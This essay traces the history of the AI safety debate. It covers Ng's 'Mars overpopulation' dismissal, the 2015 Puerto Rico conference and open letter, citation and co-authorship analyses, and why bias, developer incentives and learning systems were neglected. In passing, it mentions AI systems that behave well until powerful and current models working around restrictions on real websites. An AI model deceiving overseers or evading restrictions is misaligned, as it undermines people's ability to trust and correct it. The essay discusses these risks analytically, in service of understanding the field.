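Andrew Ng, who had built AI systems at Google and was now chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, questioned whether anything useful could be done yet about evil AI. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots, from a guy actually working on artificial intelligence*, he said he didn't work on preventing it for the same reason he didn't work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". Either might be a serious problem in hundreds of years, but he saw no realistic path from current software to such machines. He noted that translation programs had processed more text than anyone could read in a lifetime and still translated worse than people, so human learning must work very differently. He was more worried about jobs. According to Fortune (2016), he had no objection to committees on the subject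 but didn't want to sit on one.

Ng's comparison to overpopulation on Mars assumes that the problem will arrive slowly and visibly, which the people he was answering denied. MIRI added that safe AI might take longer to develop than unsafe AI. If unsafe AI were 200 years away and safe AI 250, the long wait would be little comfort. Ng's better point was that he didn't know how to work on the problem productively. Answering it required a list of problems that researchers could start on, which Russell was already helping to draft.

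### Puerto Rico

The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014, held a conference in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists eleven members of the scientific organising committee, nine of whom worked in AI. They included Russell, the founders of DeepMind, and Horvitz and Selman, who had chaired the AAAI panel. Bostrom and Yudkowsky took part but were not on the committee. Hibbard and Yudkowsky, who had argued over the smiling-faces example in 2006, both appear in the group photograph.

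The organisers separated questions that earlier debates had mixed. They held one session on whether and when people would create human-level AI, and left all discussion of machines' goals until an afternoon session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" Bostrom, Selman, Musk and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn gave talks there, and Vinge, Legg and Yudkowsky were on the panel. The organisers excluded journalists and barred anyone from sharing a speaker's remarks without permission. This probably made people franker, but the public record doesn't show whether anyone changed their mind.

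### A letter that almost anyone could sign

The conference led to an open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), which eventually collected more than 11,000 signatures. Russell and Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist, had issued a much stronger warning in 2014 with two other physicists, Stephen Hawking and Frank Wilczek. The University of Georgia's *Newsletter 2015* (2015) quotes that warning and notes that all four men also signed the letter, which it calls "rather modest".

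| Subject | The four scientists' warning, 2014 | Open letter, 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The long-term impact depends on "whether it can be controlled at all" | "our AI systems must do what we want them to do" |
| Superhuman ability | AI might out-invent researchers and out-manipulate leaders | Not mentioned |
| What could go wrong | Weapons that people "cannot even understand" | "potential pitfalls" |
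| Urgency | People are behaving as if aliens had announced their arrival and nobody had prepared | Research is "important and timely" |

The letter recommended research instead of making a claim about danger, so people could support it for quite different reasons. It doesn't contain the words "superintelligence", "extinction" or "intelligence explosion". Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Omohundro signed. So did Etzioni and Weld, who had written about safe softbots in 1994, and the neural-network researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. Dietterich signed as president of AAAI. In *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion*, Dietterich (2015) objected that talk of an explosion made it sound as if researchers were piling up "Smartonium" that might start a chain reaction.

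Far fewer of these researchers would probably have signed a letter about human extinction, so a signature is poor evidence that someone agreed with Bostrom about superintelligence. The signatures do suggest that researchers could now support work on AI safety without embarrassment.

### The list of problems

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, gave examples of the research the letter recommended. An early version, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015), thanks Hibbard, Muehlhauser, Horvitz and Dietterich, among many others, for comments. The short-term part covers unemployment, the law on driverless cars, autonomous weapons and privacy. It also divides the problem of making AI reliable into four:

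- Verification: "Did I build the system right?" This means proving that a system meets its formal requirements.
- Validity: "Did I build the right system?" The vacuum cleaner that dumps its dirt meets its requirement perfectly and fails here.
- Security: whether outsiders can manipulate the system.
- Control: "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?"

Russell and colleagues pointed out that validity cannot be proved, because nobody has a separate formal definition of "desirable" to check the requirement against. This was the same difficulty Yudkowsky had illustrated with smiling faces, now presented as a routine problem in software engineering.

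The long-term part begins with an argument about probability. Estimates of when AI will surpass people at most cognitive tasks vary widely, but few researchers would say with great confidence that the chance of this happening in the foreseeable future is negligible. That is enough to justify a modest investment in safety, just as people insure their houses without expecting a fire. The physicist Ernest Rutherford called nuclear energy "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. The example is a fair warning against confident denial, but it is selective, since AI researchers had a long record of predicting success too early.

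The insurance argument justifies a small programme, and readers can accept it without accepting Yudkowsky's much stronger claim that unfriendly AI was the likely result. But the document did include problems from his side, such as how to verify a system that repeatedly modifies itself, which MIRI's workshops had studied. Weld and Etzioni's paper and Wallach and Allen's book on machine ethics also appear in it. These lines of work had developed for twenty years with little contact, and Russell and colleagues now presented them as parts of one subject.

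### Why Selman thought opinion had shifted

In his slides for the Puerto Rico session, Selman gave practical reasons for the change among AI researchers. For fifty years they had written programs for planning, reasoning and decision-making on the assumption that something else would supply a description of the world, but nothing did. His example was the driverless car Stanley, which drove around "blind" in 2005. Once machines could see and hear, researchers could connect perception to those older techniques. He expected the combination to be "a game changer".

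Selman and Brooks drew opposite conclusions from the same advance. Brooks thought recognising images left nearly all of intelligence untouched, and said nobody was seriously trying to connect a robot to broad knowledge of the world. Selman thought perception was the missing piece that would make the other pieces useful, and pointed to RoboBrain, a project to build a shared store of knowledge for household robots.

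Selman also observed that the core ideas of deep learning dated from the mid-1980s but had needed computers and datasets several orders of magnitude larger than those available then. He counted this as evidence for Moravec's view that hardware was the main obstacle. Many specialists had given up on neural networks and didn't foresee their success, which is a reason to discount practitioners' forecasts, including Selman's. He was cautious about language, and gave an example of a sentence he thought machines might not understand: "The large ball crashed right through the table because it was made of Styrofoam." Language models now routinely work out that "it" refers to the table.

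Selman was describing his colleagues from memory rather than from a survey, but if he was right, most of them changed their minds because of results in their own laboratories, and they encountered Bostrom's arguments at a convenient moment. Selman also cited unprecedented commercial interest from Google, Facebook and Baidu. He found no consensus on what to do. He thought a ban on lethal autonomous drones seemed possible, but restricting the technology behind them would be much harder because self-driving cars use the same methods. He preferred to build safeguards into AI systems, such as a separate program that monitors the main one.

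### Face to face in Washington

On 30 June 2015 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, held a panel that brought together some of the people in the dispute. Krakovna's *ITIF panel on superintelligence with Russell and Soares* (2015) lists the participants as Russell, Nate Soares of MIRI, the AI researchers Manuela Veloso and Ronald Arkin, and ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson. In its advance notice, *Are Super Intelligent Computers Really A Threat to Humanity?* (2015), ITIF mentioned the latest *Terminator* film and asked whether the sky was really falling.

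The speakers disagreed less than this suggested. ITIF's *Will Super Intelligent Computers Become an Existential Threat to Humanity?* (2015) reports general agreement that AI could do a great deal of good, including helping to reduce poverty. Soares, quoted in FedScoop's *Is artificial intelligence a threat?*, said he was not telling people to "Stop doing AI". He complained that billions of dollars a year went into making machines more capable and very little into safety.

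They disagreed mainly about whether safety research could come first. In CIO's *The Terminator question*, Arkin argued that without basic research on AI there would be nothing to worry about yet. Veloso thought people would come to trust AI by using it, as they had with earlier computing: "eventually things become familiar to us." Building trust through use has worked for most technology, because early failures are usually small and engineers learn from them. It gives less protection against a machine that behaves well until it is powerful, or one whose first serious failure is irreversible. Whether such machines were likely depended on questions of speed and testing that Hanson and Yudkowsky had not settled in 2008.

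### A poll with one question

In 2016 Etzioni, who by then ran the Allen Institute for AI, complained in *MIT Technology Review* that Bostrom relied on surveys of people whose expertise was doubtful. He ran his own poll and published it under the headline that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. But he had asked them only when superintelligence would arrive. Of those who answered, 67.5 percent chose "more than 25 years" and about a quarter chose "never". Etzioni considered anything more than 25 years away "beyond the foreseeable horizon", so he counted over 90 percent of respondents as unworried.

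Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that people can expect a danger to be forty years away and still want to prepare for it, as many do with climate change. Russell was himself an example, having answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's poll. They also noted that when Bostrom asked the most-cited researchers about harm, more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15 percent chance of a bad outcome. Their criticism of Etzioni's poll was right, but their own figure came from only 29 people.

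Etzioni answered that everyone agreed on using data and that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He apologised for quoting an anonymous researcher who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He did not explain how a question about dates could show what people thought about danger.

### Where the disputants stand now

Searle died in 2025. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford closed in April 2024 after facing "increasing administrative headwinds" from the philosophy faculty, according to its final statement. Russell has kept to his argument about objectives. In Scientific American he proposed that a machine's only purpose should be to realise human values, and in 2023 he signed a call for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems.

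In a 2017 interview with the Stanford Graduate School of Business, Ng repeated the Mars comparison and said that hype about evil AI was hiding job losses. In 2024 he opposed a California bill that would have set safety requirements for the largest models. Today's models still learn from far more text than any person could read, as he observed in 2015, but this has held them back much less than he expected. Some of them have worked around restrictions on real websites without any sign of malice, which fits Russell's account of the danger better than Ng's.

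Brooks has published dated predictions about AI since 2018 and grades them every January. His doubts about embodied AI, meaning AI that acts through a physical body, have held up better than his doubts about AI's understanding. In November 2026 Robohub reported that a new study of the field still listed embodied AI as an open grand challenge. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun all signed the mild letter of 2015. Since 2023 Hinton and Bengio have warned that AI could cause human extinction, while LeCun has repeatedly dismissed such fears.

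## What do citations show about who listened to whom?

Reference lists are somewhat better evidence of who read whom than shared signatures, because a writer has to pick each entry. Etzioni and Yudkowsky signed the same open letter in 2015, but that doesn't show that either had read the other's work. The reference lists of Chalmers's 2010 article and the research priorities document of January 2015 are useful to compare. A philosopher wrote the first, and an AI researcher (Russell), a physicist (Tegmark) and a researcher at Bostrom's institute (Dewey) wrote the second.

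### A small count

The count covers all 50 entries in the list that Chalmers printed, and the 39 works that Russell and colleagues cited in the long-term part of their document, which deals with machines that might surpass people. It leaves out anything the authors wrote or co-wrote themselves, which removes seven entries from the first group and four from the second. It also omits Muehlhauser and Salamon's 2012 chapter and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, for want of their complete reference lists. The first author decides where each entry goes:

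- Practitioners are people whose main work at the time was building AI or doing technical research on it, including mathematical research.
- Philosophers are people who worked mainly in philosophy.
- Futurists are any remaining authors whose cited work is non-fiction about the long-term future of technology.
- Everything else, including novels and news reports, goes under "others".

| Group | Chalmers, 2010 (43 entries) | Research priorities, long-term part, 2015 (35 entries) |
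|---|---|---|
| Practitioners | 8: Hofstadter, Legg, Moravec (2), Omohundro (2), Schmidhuber, Solomonoff | 24: Chu, Fallenstein, Halpern (3), Hammond, Hibbard (3), Horvitz (3), LaVictoire, Omohundro, Orseau, Shanahan, Soares (6), Tennenholtz, Yampolskiy |
| Philosophers | 12: Block, Bostrom (3), Dainton, Dreyfus, Floridi, Lucas, Parfit, Searle, Unger, Wallach | 3: Bostrom (2), Chalmers |
| Futurists | 15: Good, Hanson (3), Joy, Kurzweil, Sandberg, Smart, Strout, Vinge (2), Yudkowsky (4) | 2: Good, Vinge |
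| Others | 8: Campbell, Egan, Flynn, Penrose, Sawyer (2), Shalizi, Ulam | 6: Hintze, Weaver, Wissner-Gross, two news reports, one website |

The practitioners' share rises from 19 to 69 percent, and the futurists' share falls from 35 to 6 percent. But these figures depend heavily on how one classifies a few doubtful cases. If Yudkowsky and Kurzweil count as practitioners, Chalmers cited 13 works by practitioners and 10 by futurists. In the 2015 column, eight of the practitioners' papers are by MIRI's researchers and their collaborators, and three are by Hibbard. Someone who regarded all these authors as futurists would count 13 works by each group. Good was a statistician, Hanson an economist, and Moravec a roboticist whose two cited books are forecasts, so someone else might reasonably classify them differently too.

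The number of philosophers cited fell from 12 to 3 mostly because the papers cover different subjects. Eight of the twelve works that Chalmers cited are about whether machines can think, consciousness or personal identity, topics that Russell and colleagues didn't discuss.

Some of the differences don't depend on the sorting. None of the 95 entries in the complete 2015 list is by Kurzweil, Hanson, Joy, Moravec or Hofstadter. Only four works appear in both complete lists: Good's 1965 article, Vinge's 1993 essay, a 2007 talk by Omohundro, and Wallach and Allen's *Moral Machines*.

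Chalmers cited four pieces that Yudkowsky had written alone, three of them pages on Yudkowsky's own website. The January 2015 list, from a document by mainstream researchers, includes two mathematical papers he wrote with collaborators but none of his essays. His name does not appear in it because the list shortens long strings of authors to "et al."

The 2015 list also splits almost completely in two, although the document brought both lines of work together. Russell and colleagues cited 58 works in the introduction and short-term part and 39 in the long-term part. Only two works appear in both: the AAAI panel's interim report and a book by the AI researcher Murray Shanahan. Weld and Etzioni's paper and *Moral Machines* are both in the short-term part. The long-term part mentions machine ethics only to warn that spelling out human preferences "in the style of near-future machine ethics may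 not be practical".

### Citing people in order to be believed

Muehlhauser and Salamon's chapter opens with Turing, Good, the mathematician John von Neumann, Minsky and Solomonoff. The choice is shrewd because none of the five made his reputation as a futurist and some of them helped found computing and AI, which makes it harder to dismiss the intelligence explosion as science fiction. The list shows that the idea is old and that very able people took it seriously. It is weak evidence that the idea is true, because it leaves out eminent people who didn't take it seriously.

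Muehlhauser and Helm began their chapter with "Many researchers have argued", and cited nine works for the warning that a powerful AI with the wrong goals could be disastrous. Those works have ten authors, five of whom (Yudkowsky, Joshua Fox, Shulman, Salamon and Muehlhauser himself) worked for the Singularity Institute or were associated with it. The other five were Joy, Bostrom, Chalmers, the judge Richard Posner and the economist David Friedman, none of whom was an AI researcher. Several researchers did hold this view, but a reader who took the nine citations for nine independent judgements would overestimate the support for it.

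Chalmers used citations in almost the opposite way. He wrote that academics had mostly neglected the singularity and named just four exceptions, Bostrom, Hanson, Hofstadter and Moravec. He also acknowledged that others had discussed his main themes many times, especially outside universities. This was generous to the futurists, and the lack of academic work helped justify his article. But he overstated the neglect a little, since his own reference list includes Legg's doctoral thesis at the University of Lugano, *Machine Superintelligence*.

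In *Can intelligence explode*, Hutter (2012) called Chalmers's article the first comprehensive philosophical analysis of the singularity "in a respected philosophy journal" and presented his own article as an addition to it. Although Hutter was an AI researcher who had devised AIXI, he still found it useful to cite a philosopher's article and mention the journal's standing.

Russell and colleagues used the AAAI panel in a similar way. They described their document as "a natural continuation" of the panel's work and other efforts, which linked it to AAAI. In their section on keeping control of advanced systems, they quoted the panel at length as sceptical about an intelligence explosion but still wanting more research. Between those two statements, they used an ellipsis in place of words from Horvitz and Selman's report that extend the panel's scepticism to a "coming singularity" and to "the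 large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems".

The missing words therefore concerned the subject of the section. They may have been cut only for brevity, and Horvitz and Selman had both commented on the document, so they presumably had no strong objection. The panel had recommended the research, but anyone who read only the quotation would think the panel was less sceptical about losing control than it was.

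### Reading without citing, and citing without reading

Horvitz and Selman's report has no reference list. It names Kurzweil and Asimov, but not Good, Bostrom, Yudkowsky or Omohundro. The panelists had reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion, and the report uses Good's phrase in quotation marks, so counting citations would understate what they knew. The report also refers to research on rules that resemble Asimov's laws, but doesn't name the paper on that subject by Etzioni, one of the panelists.

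The choice of names still affected how outsiders saw the subject. The report gave "popular novels and movies" as the source of the worry about losing control, so readers who wanted to learn more had no article to look up. That may have been an accident of a short interim report, but it made the other side's arguments easy to overlook.

Acknowledgements sometimes record contact that reference lists omit. Chalmers thanked two AI researchers, Hutter and McDermott, for their comments on his argument, but neither appears among his references.

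A citation also doesn't prove that anyone read the source. When Russell and colleagues asked whether autonomous weapons could comply with humanitarian law, they cited a 2000 article by the lawyers Robin Churchill and Geir Ulfstein whose title begins "Autonomous institutional arrangements in multilateral environmental agreements". The article is about the bodies that run environmental treaties, not weapons. Somebody probably searched for "autonomous" and "international law" and didn't open the result. The reference was still there when *AI Magazine* published the document the following winter.

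In the magazine version, Russell and colleagues cited *Moral Machines* in the text, but the book is missing from the reference list. Anyone counting citations from that list would conclude that they had ignored it.

Writers also cite people to disagree with them. Chalmers cited Searle, Block, Dreyfus, Penrose and Lucas (a philosopher who had used Gödel's theorem against AI before Penrose did) mainly to explain why their objections didn't defeat his argument. They influenced what he wrote without persuading him, and a citation count can't distinguish such influence from agreement. Finding out what researchers took from one another requires comparing drafts, reading correspondence or, as ethnographers of AI safety have done, spending time with them.

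### Did research take off in 2015?

Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, counted papers on a much larger scale. They searched Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar for work published from 1985 to 2019 in eleven areas, including AI ethics, explainability, fairness, value alignment and reward hacking. They adjusted their Scopus searches until about 90 percent of a sample of results belonged to the intended area, then ran the same searches on the other two databases.

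Juric and colleagues found a marked increase in research from 2015. Bostrom's book and the open letter don't explain the details of this increase very well. Interpretability, which tries to make a system's decisions understandable to people, contributed most of the growth, and Juric and colleagues thought that near-term uses such as transport and medicine were driving the fastest-growing areas. Research on reward hacking and interruptibility (whether people can safely stop a system), which was closer to what Bostrom and MIRI worried about, remained small. AI ethics had been growing steadily since 2003, and faster from 2010, well before the book appeared. Policy research hardly existed until 2018.

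The method has other weaknesses. The 90 percent figure measures how many of the papers found were relevant, but not how many relevant papers the searches missed. Because the field's vocabulary changed around 2015, part of the rise may also reflect new labels. The searches also picked up much ordinary applied research. *Expert Systems with Applications* published the most technical papers of any journal, 249, and 1,289 papers had "forecasting" as a keyword.

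Juric and colleagues acknowledged that they hadn't read all the papers, that the number of places to publish had grown, and that much interesting work appeared only on blogs or in the comments below them. By then, MIRI had decided not to publish most of its research. A database of journals and conferences is therefore least complete for the people who argued about superintelligence outside universities.

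### A gap between safety and ethics

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) looked at who writes papers with whom. They chose not to use citations as a measure because they considered them a noisy sign of whether one researcher had taken in another's ideas. Writing a paper together requires much more contact than citing one.

The study started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. It kept those containing at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to discard any that weren't really about either subject, which left 6,442. It labelled a paper "pure" if all its keywords came from one list and "mixed" if they came from both, and labelled authors the same way. Only 609 papers, or 9.5 percent, were mixed.

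For the network of authors, Roytburg and Miller used the 4,564 people who had at least two papers. They reported that 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics. The figure for safety researchers alone was 73.5 percent, and for ethics researchers 68.2 percent. It looks strange that the overall figure is higher than both, but there is a simple explanation. Suppose there are 100 links between the two sides. The separate percentages then imply about 277 links within safety and 214 within ethics, so

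(277 + 214) ÷ (277 + 214 + 100) = 83.1 percent.

The calculation gives the headline figure only if it leaves out every link to a mixed author, and 2,328 of the 4,564 authors (51 percent) were mixed. The figure therefore describes only how the two pure groups treat each other. The division is still real, because only about half of the pure authors' links would have stayed on one side if they had chosen partners at random. But "mixed" includes anyone with even a single keyword from the other list, so the true separation is hard to state in one number.

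The links that crossed the gap depended on a small share of people and papers. About 5 percent of papers accounted for more than 85 percent of these links. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors, just under 9 percent of the network, the share of collaborations that stayed within one side rose from 83.1 to 90.7 percent.

In their historical introduction, Roytburg and Miller write that AI safety began with philosophers such as Bostrom and Yudkowsky, which could link this division to the old separation between machine ethics and superintelligence. Their data start in 2020, so they can't test either the claim or the link.

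There are also good reasons to doubt that the split between the two clusters descends directly from the earlier disputes. The ethics research they describe grew out of critical theory and the social study of science, and deals with biased data, accountability and harm to disadvantaged groups. The Andersons' program for medical dilemmas belonged to a different project that also used the word "ethics". Most of the 4,564 authors were probably not publishing when Yudkowsky and Hibbard argued in 2006. People also tend to write papers with colleagues in the same building who use the same methods, and this alone could produce two clusters.

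Researchers could test the connection by building the same network for each year from about 2005, with keywords suited to each period, and tracking the participants in the early disputes, their students and their co-authors. If the two clusters grew outwards from those people, the case that they descend from the early disputes would be fairly strong. If they formed mainly among newcomers after 2015, their resemblance to the earlier separation would be mostly a coincidence.

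## Was credibility the reason some questions were neglected?

Co-authorship records can show that two groups rarely wrote together, but not why. People may have avoided subjects that would have damaged their credibility. Practitioners didn't want to look like futurists, and many of those who feared superintelligence wanted mathematicians to respect them. A lack of money, primitive technology or self-interest could have had the same effect, so each explanation has to account for which questions were neglected.

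### Drawing a line around science

*Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (Gieryn, 1983) used the term "boundary work" to describe how scientists win authority by contrasting science favourably with something else. One of Gieryn's examples was John Tyndall, a Victorian lecturer who wanted more public support for science. Tyndall presented science as a matter of useful facts when he argued against the clergy, and he encouraged a proposal to test prayer by comparing a hospital's death rates before and after the nation prayed for it. He presented science as pure theory when he contrasted it with the work of engineers, who had built steam engines without much help from scientists.

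Gieryn identified three occasions for boundary work, and the disputes over AI offer a possible case of each:

- Scientists want authority over someone else's subject. Greenfield offered a neuroscientist's "reality checks" on Chalmers's philosophical arguments.
- They want to keep rivals out of their own subject. Brooks described the prominent people who were worried as "in tech but not AI".
- They want freedom from outside control. The AAAI panel stressed AI's slow progress when it explained why its meeting differed from the biologists' meeting of 1975, which had taken place during a moratorium.

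A contrast alone is weak evidence, because people may just think their rivals are wrong. A standard that speakers apply only to outsiders would be stronger evidence. Brooks came close to applying such a standard, since his essay also cited evidence that AI experts forecast no better than anyone else. The panel's report used Kurzweil to represent the utopian view, although he had spent years building machines that read printed text and recognised speech.

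Gieryn didn't accuse the scientists he studied of bad faith, since science really is both practical and theoretical. Similarly, AI really was progressing slowly in 2009. People can therefore do boundary work even when they draw the boundary accurately, and evidence of boundary work doesn't show that it changed what anyone studied.

### Machines that learn from data

Hibbard asked in 2005 how to motivate a learning machine, and Steinhardt pressed Yudkowsky on a similar question in 2013. Mainstream researchers had already produced relevant work. In 2000 Ng and Russell published algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning, the method of inferring goals from behaviour that Steinhardt later described to Yudkowsky. In 2004 Ng and Pieter Abbeel used it to teach a simulated car different driving styles from demonstrations. Ng said in 2015 that he saw no productive way to work on the danger of evil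 AI, although inverse reinforcement learning, which he had helped to invent, was one of the main candidates.

Other researchers studied how learning systems fail. In 2004 a group at the University of Washington analysed spam filtering as a game in which spammers adapt to the filter. In December 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that a neural network could misclassify a picture after changes too small for people to notice.

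Practitioners probably left this work out of the argument about superintelligence because they had a different purpose. Abbeel and Ng wanted a car to drive well without making programmers specify every trade-off by hand, and they could do that without asking what goals a far more capable learner would have. Fear for their reputations can't explain the omission, because practitioners had published the work at respectable conferences. Credibility better explains the choices of MIRI, whose preference for well-defined mathematical problems led it away from learning systems, although its researchers also doubted that such systems could ever be safe.

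### Harm from systems already in use

In 1988 Britain's Commission for Racial Equality reported on a computer program that St George's Hospital Medical School in London had used to decide which applicants to interview. The program marked down women and people with non-European names. The doctor who wrote it had adjusted it until it agreed with the human selectors more than 90 percent of the time, so it reproduced their prejudices too. This was a real case of a machine doing harm because it closely matched people's judgements, reported eighteen years before Hibbard and Yudkowsky argued about smiling faces.

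In 1996 Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum set out a general account of bias in computer systems. In 2013 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney searched for more than 2,000 people's names online. On one website, names given mostly to black children were 25 percent more likely to bring up an advertisement suggesting an arrest record.

The people arguing about superintelligence hardly mentioned such work. Some had a moral reason for concentrating on extinction. With seven billion people alive, reducing the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would save seven million lives on average, and Bostrom also counted all the generations that might follow. This argument does not depend on credibility, but it applies only if someone can reduce the risk. Nobody could measure whether a paper on superintelligence had done so, whereas a medical school could correct its program and count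 the interviews to see whether the change had worked.

The division outlasted the early disputes. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) that many researchers define AI safety as preventing harm from AI but in practice treat bias, misinformation and privacy as marginal to it. They would include any project that aims to prevent or reduce such harm. They think the boundary matters because it influences what researchers read, whom they work with and who is listened to as an expert. Someone who thinks extinction is the greatest danger could accept their definition and still prioritize preventing it, but would have to argue for that priority rather than dismiss other harms as another field's business.

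### Developers and their incentives

Vinge argued in 1993 that competition would favour dangerous machines, and Hibbard complained in 2003 that the Singularity Institute dismissed politics. The clearest early analysis is *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 report by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. In their model, each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety finishes first, and its machine avoids disaster with a probability equal to the team's chosen safety level.

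Suppose one team has a skill of 1 and its rival 0.6. If the rival abandons all precautions, its score is 0.6. The better team can then win only with a safety level below 0.4, which leaves a more than 60 percent chance of disaster. The three authors also found that the danger could increase when teams knew more about one another's progress. A safety institute that persuaded companies to share such information might therefore increase the danger.

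Two reasons for the neglect of incentives are well documented. One is credibility. When Muehlhauser explained MIRI's move from strategy to mathematics, he said that academics were far more interested in technical work. The other is that there were few developers to study. DeepMind, which openly aimed at general intelligence, was founded only in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. Before then, anyone writing about the incentives of AGI companies had to discuss mostly hypothetical ones.

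### The memory of broken promises

Exaggerated claims had hurt AI researchers before. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a critical report on the field, and the British government then cut most of its support for AI. In the late 1980s the market for specialised AI computers collapsed, and American funding shrank too. Researchers call such periods "AI winters". In 2005 Markoff reported that some computer scientists had avoided the phrase "artificial intelligence" in the worst years for fear of being seen as dreamers.

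This history helps to explain why many practitioners disliked talk of superintelligence, even when it came from people who feared it. A warning that machines may soon outwit humanity implies that AI researchers are about to have enormous success, and promises of that kind had hurt them before. The dislike lasted well beyond 2015. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the AI professor David Krueger recalls that until quite recently most academics considered alignment "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models work, compares the feeling to suspicion of someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Horvitz had made a similar comparison in 2009 when he mentioned the Rapture.

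But the AI winters explain much less about why the three subjects were neglected. A researcher could report that a spam filter was easy to fool, or that a medical school's computer program was unfair, without promising anything about the future of AI. Futurists had no grants to lose in a winter, and most of them neglected these subjects too.

### What the money paid for

The Singularity Institute was small. Karnofsky's figures imply that its 2009 budget was less than $594,000. According to Ough, the technology entrepreneur James Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute began with a share that could fund a few people for three years.

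AI safety did not receive a large sum until January 2015, when Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million. That July the institute announced about $7 million in grants to 37 projects, at least eleven times the Singularity Institute's 2009 budget. The biggest grant, $1.5 million, went to an AI policy centre led by Bostrom, and MIRI received $250,000. Russell, Dietterich, Weld and Veloso also received grants. Some projects dealt with learning systems and others with weapons or the economy, so the neglected subjects attracted researchers quickly once someone paid for the work.

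Money limited how much research people could do, but it poorly explains which subjects they chose. Sweeney needed little more than a list of names and a web browser, and three authors produced the racing model with some algebra. Bostrom's institute could also choose its subjects freely. It spent its early years mainly on the ethics of human enhancement, partly through a project funded by the European Union, and gave AI more attention in the early 2010s, when machine learning was improving. Ough describes its habit of picking neglected topics, so a secure grant evidently gave its staff some freedom to work on unfashionable subjects.

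The sums have since grown much larger. Transformer reports that one funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder.

### Was there anything to experiment on?

The state of the technology explains the timing better than money does. Szegedy's discovery came about a year after neural networks began to win image-recognition contests. After working at Bostrom's institute, Christiano and Jan Leike helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a system's outputs and the system learns to produce what they prefer. Hibbard had proposed in 2001 that machines should learn from human reactions, but no machine at the time could have learned to write an essay that way.

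Even without capable AI systems, researchers could have studied simpler versions of the problem. In 2009 Bradley Knox and Peter Stone trained a program to play Tetris by having a person signal approval or disapproval as it played. Anyone interested in Hibbard's proposal could have used a similar program to test whether a learner would pursue the signals at the expense of the game. A toy experiment wouldn't have settled what a superintelligence would do, but it might have given Hibbard and Yudkowsky results to discuss besides the hypothetical example of smiling faces.

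### Whose interests?

Musk, Thiel and Tallinn all gave money to people who worried about superintelligence, and all three were early investors in DeepMind. Donors with shares in an AI company have a financial reason to prefer research on machines' goals to research on companies' incentives. Musk has said he invested to keep an eye on the technology, and that may well be true. There is no good evidence that any of the three steered researchers away from studying companies' incentives, and Tallinn spoke publicly about the dangers.

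Evidence of commercial pressure is stronger for recent years. Burrell and Metcalf (2024), in *Introduction for the special issue of “Ideologies of AI”*, argue that the power, wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what mainstream computer science publications can say. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched research for unflattering implications, and that this affected which projects people took on. But in the 1990s and 2000s, most of the people in these disputes worked for universities or small nonprofits, so employers' interests can't explain much of the earlier neglect.

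People's interests also include wanting to keep working with their friends. In *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and four co-authors (2024) describe people concerned with advanced AI as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They examined four of its main activities, which were online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions, and found that recruitment and research reinforced each other. For example, a student might join a group that reads *Superintelligence*, choose a career on the group's advice, and take ideas from the community's forums into an AI company. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried helped the community expand through his FTX foundation, which dissolved when his exchange went bankrupt.

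The study helps explain how a field can keep asking the same questions after its original reasons for choosing them have gone. People who learn what matters from the same forums tend to notice the same gaps. But Ahmed and her co-authors deliberately left parallel communities, such as AI ethics, for others to study in depth. Most disciplines also recruit students and award prizes, so it's hard to tell how unusual this one is. Much of what they describe developed after 2015.

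Other evidence partly supports the charge of insularity. Krueger collected safety researchers' reasons for not publishing in ordinary machine-learning venues, including "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." In a pilot study for *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) checked ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations seriously, but none cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its main claim. The sample was tiny, one person coded it, and the study included no other AI papers for comparison.

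### The argument from ancestry

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, offered a more hostile explanation in a 2024 paper. They grouped seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism (hopes for humanity's future in space), rationalism, effective altruism (a movement to do the most good with one's money and career) and longtermism (the view that the distant future matters enormously). On *The TESCREAL Bundle*, its web page about the paper, Gebru's research institute DAIR asks how AGI became a dominant goal in AI. Gebru and Torres answer that the values behind much of the pursuit of AGI come from twentieth-century eugenics, which tried to improve humanity by controlling who had children. They also argue that talk of utopia and extinction distracts people from the harm AI does now.

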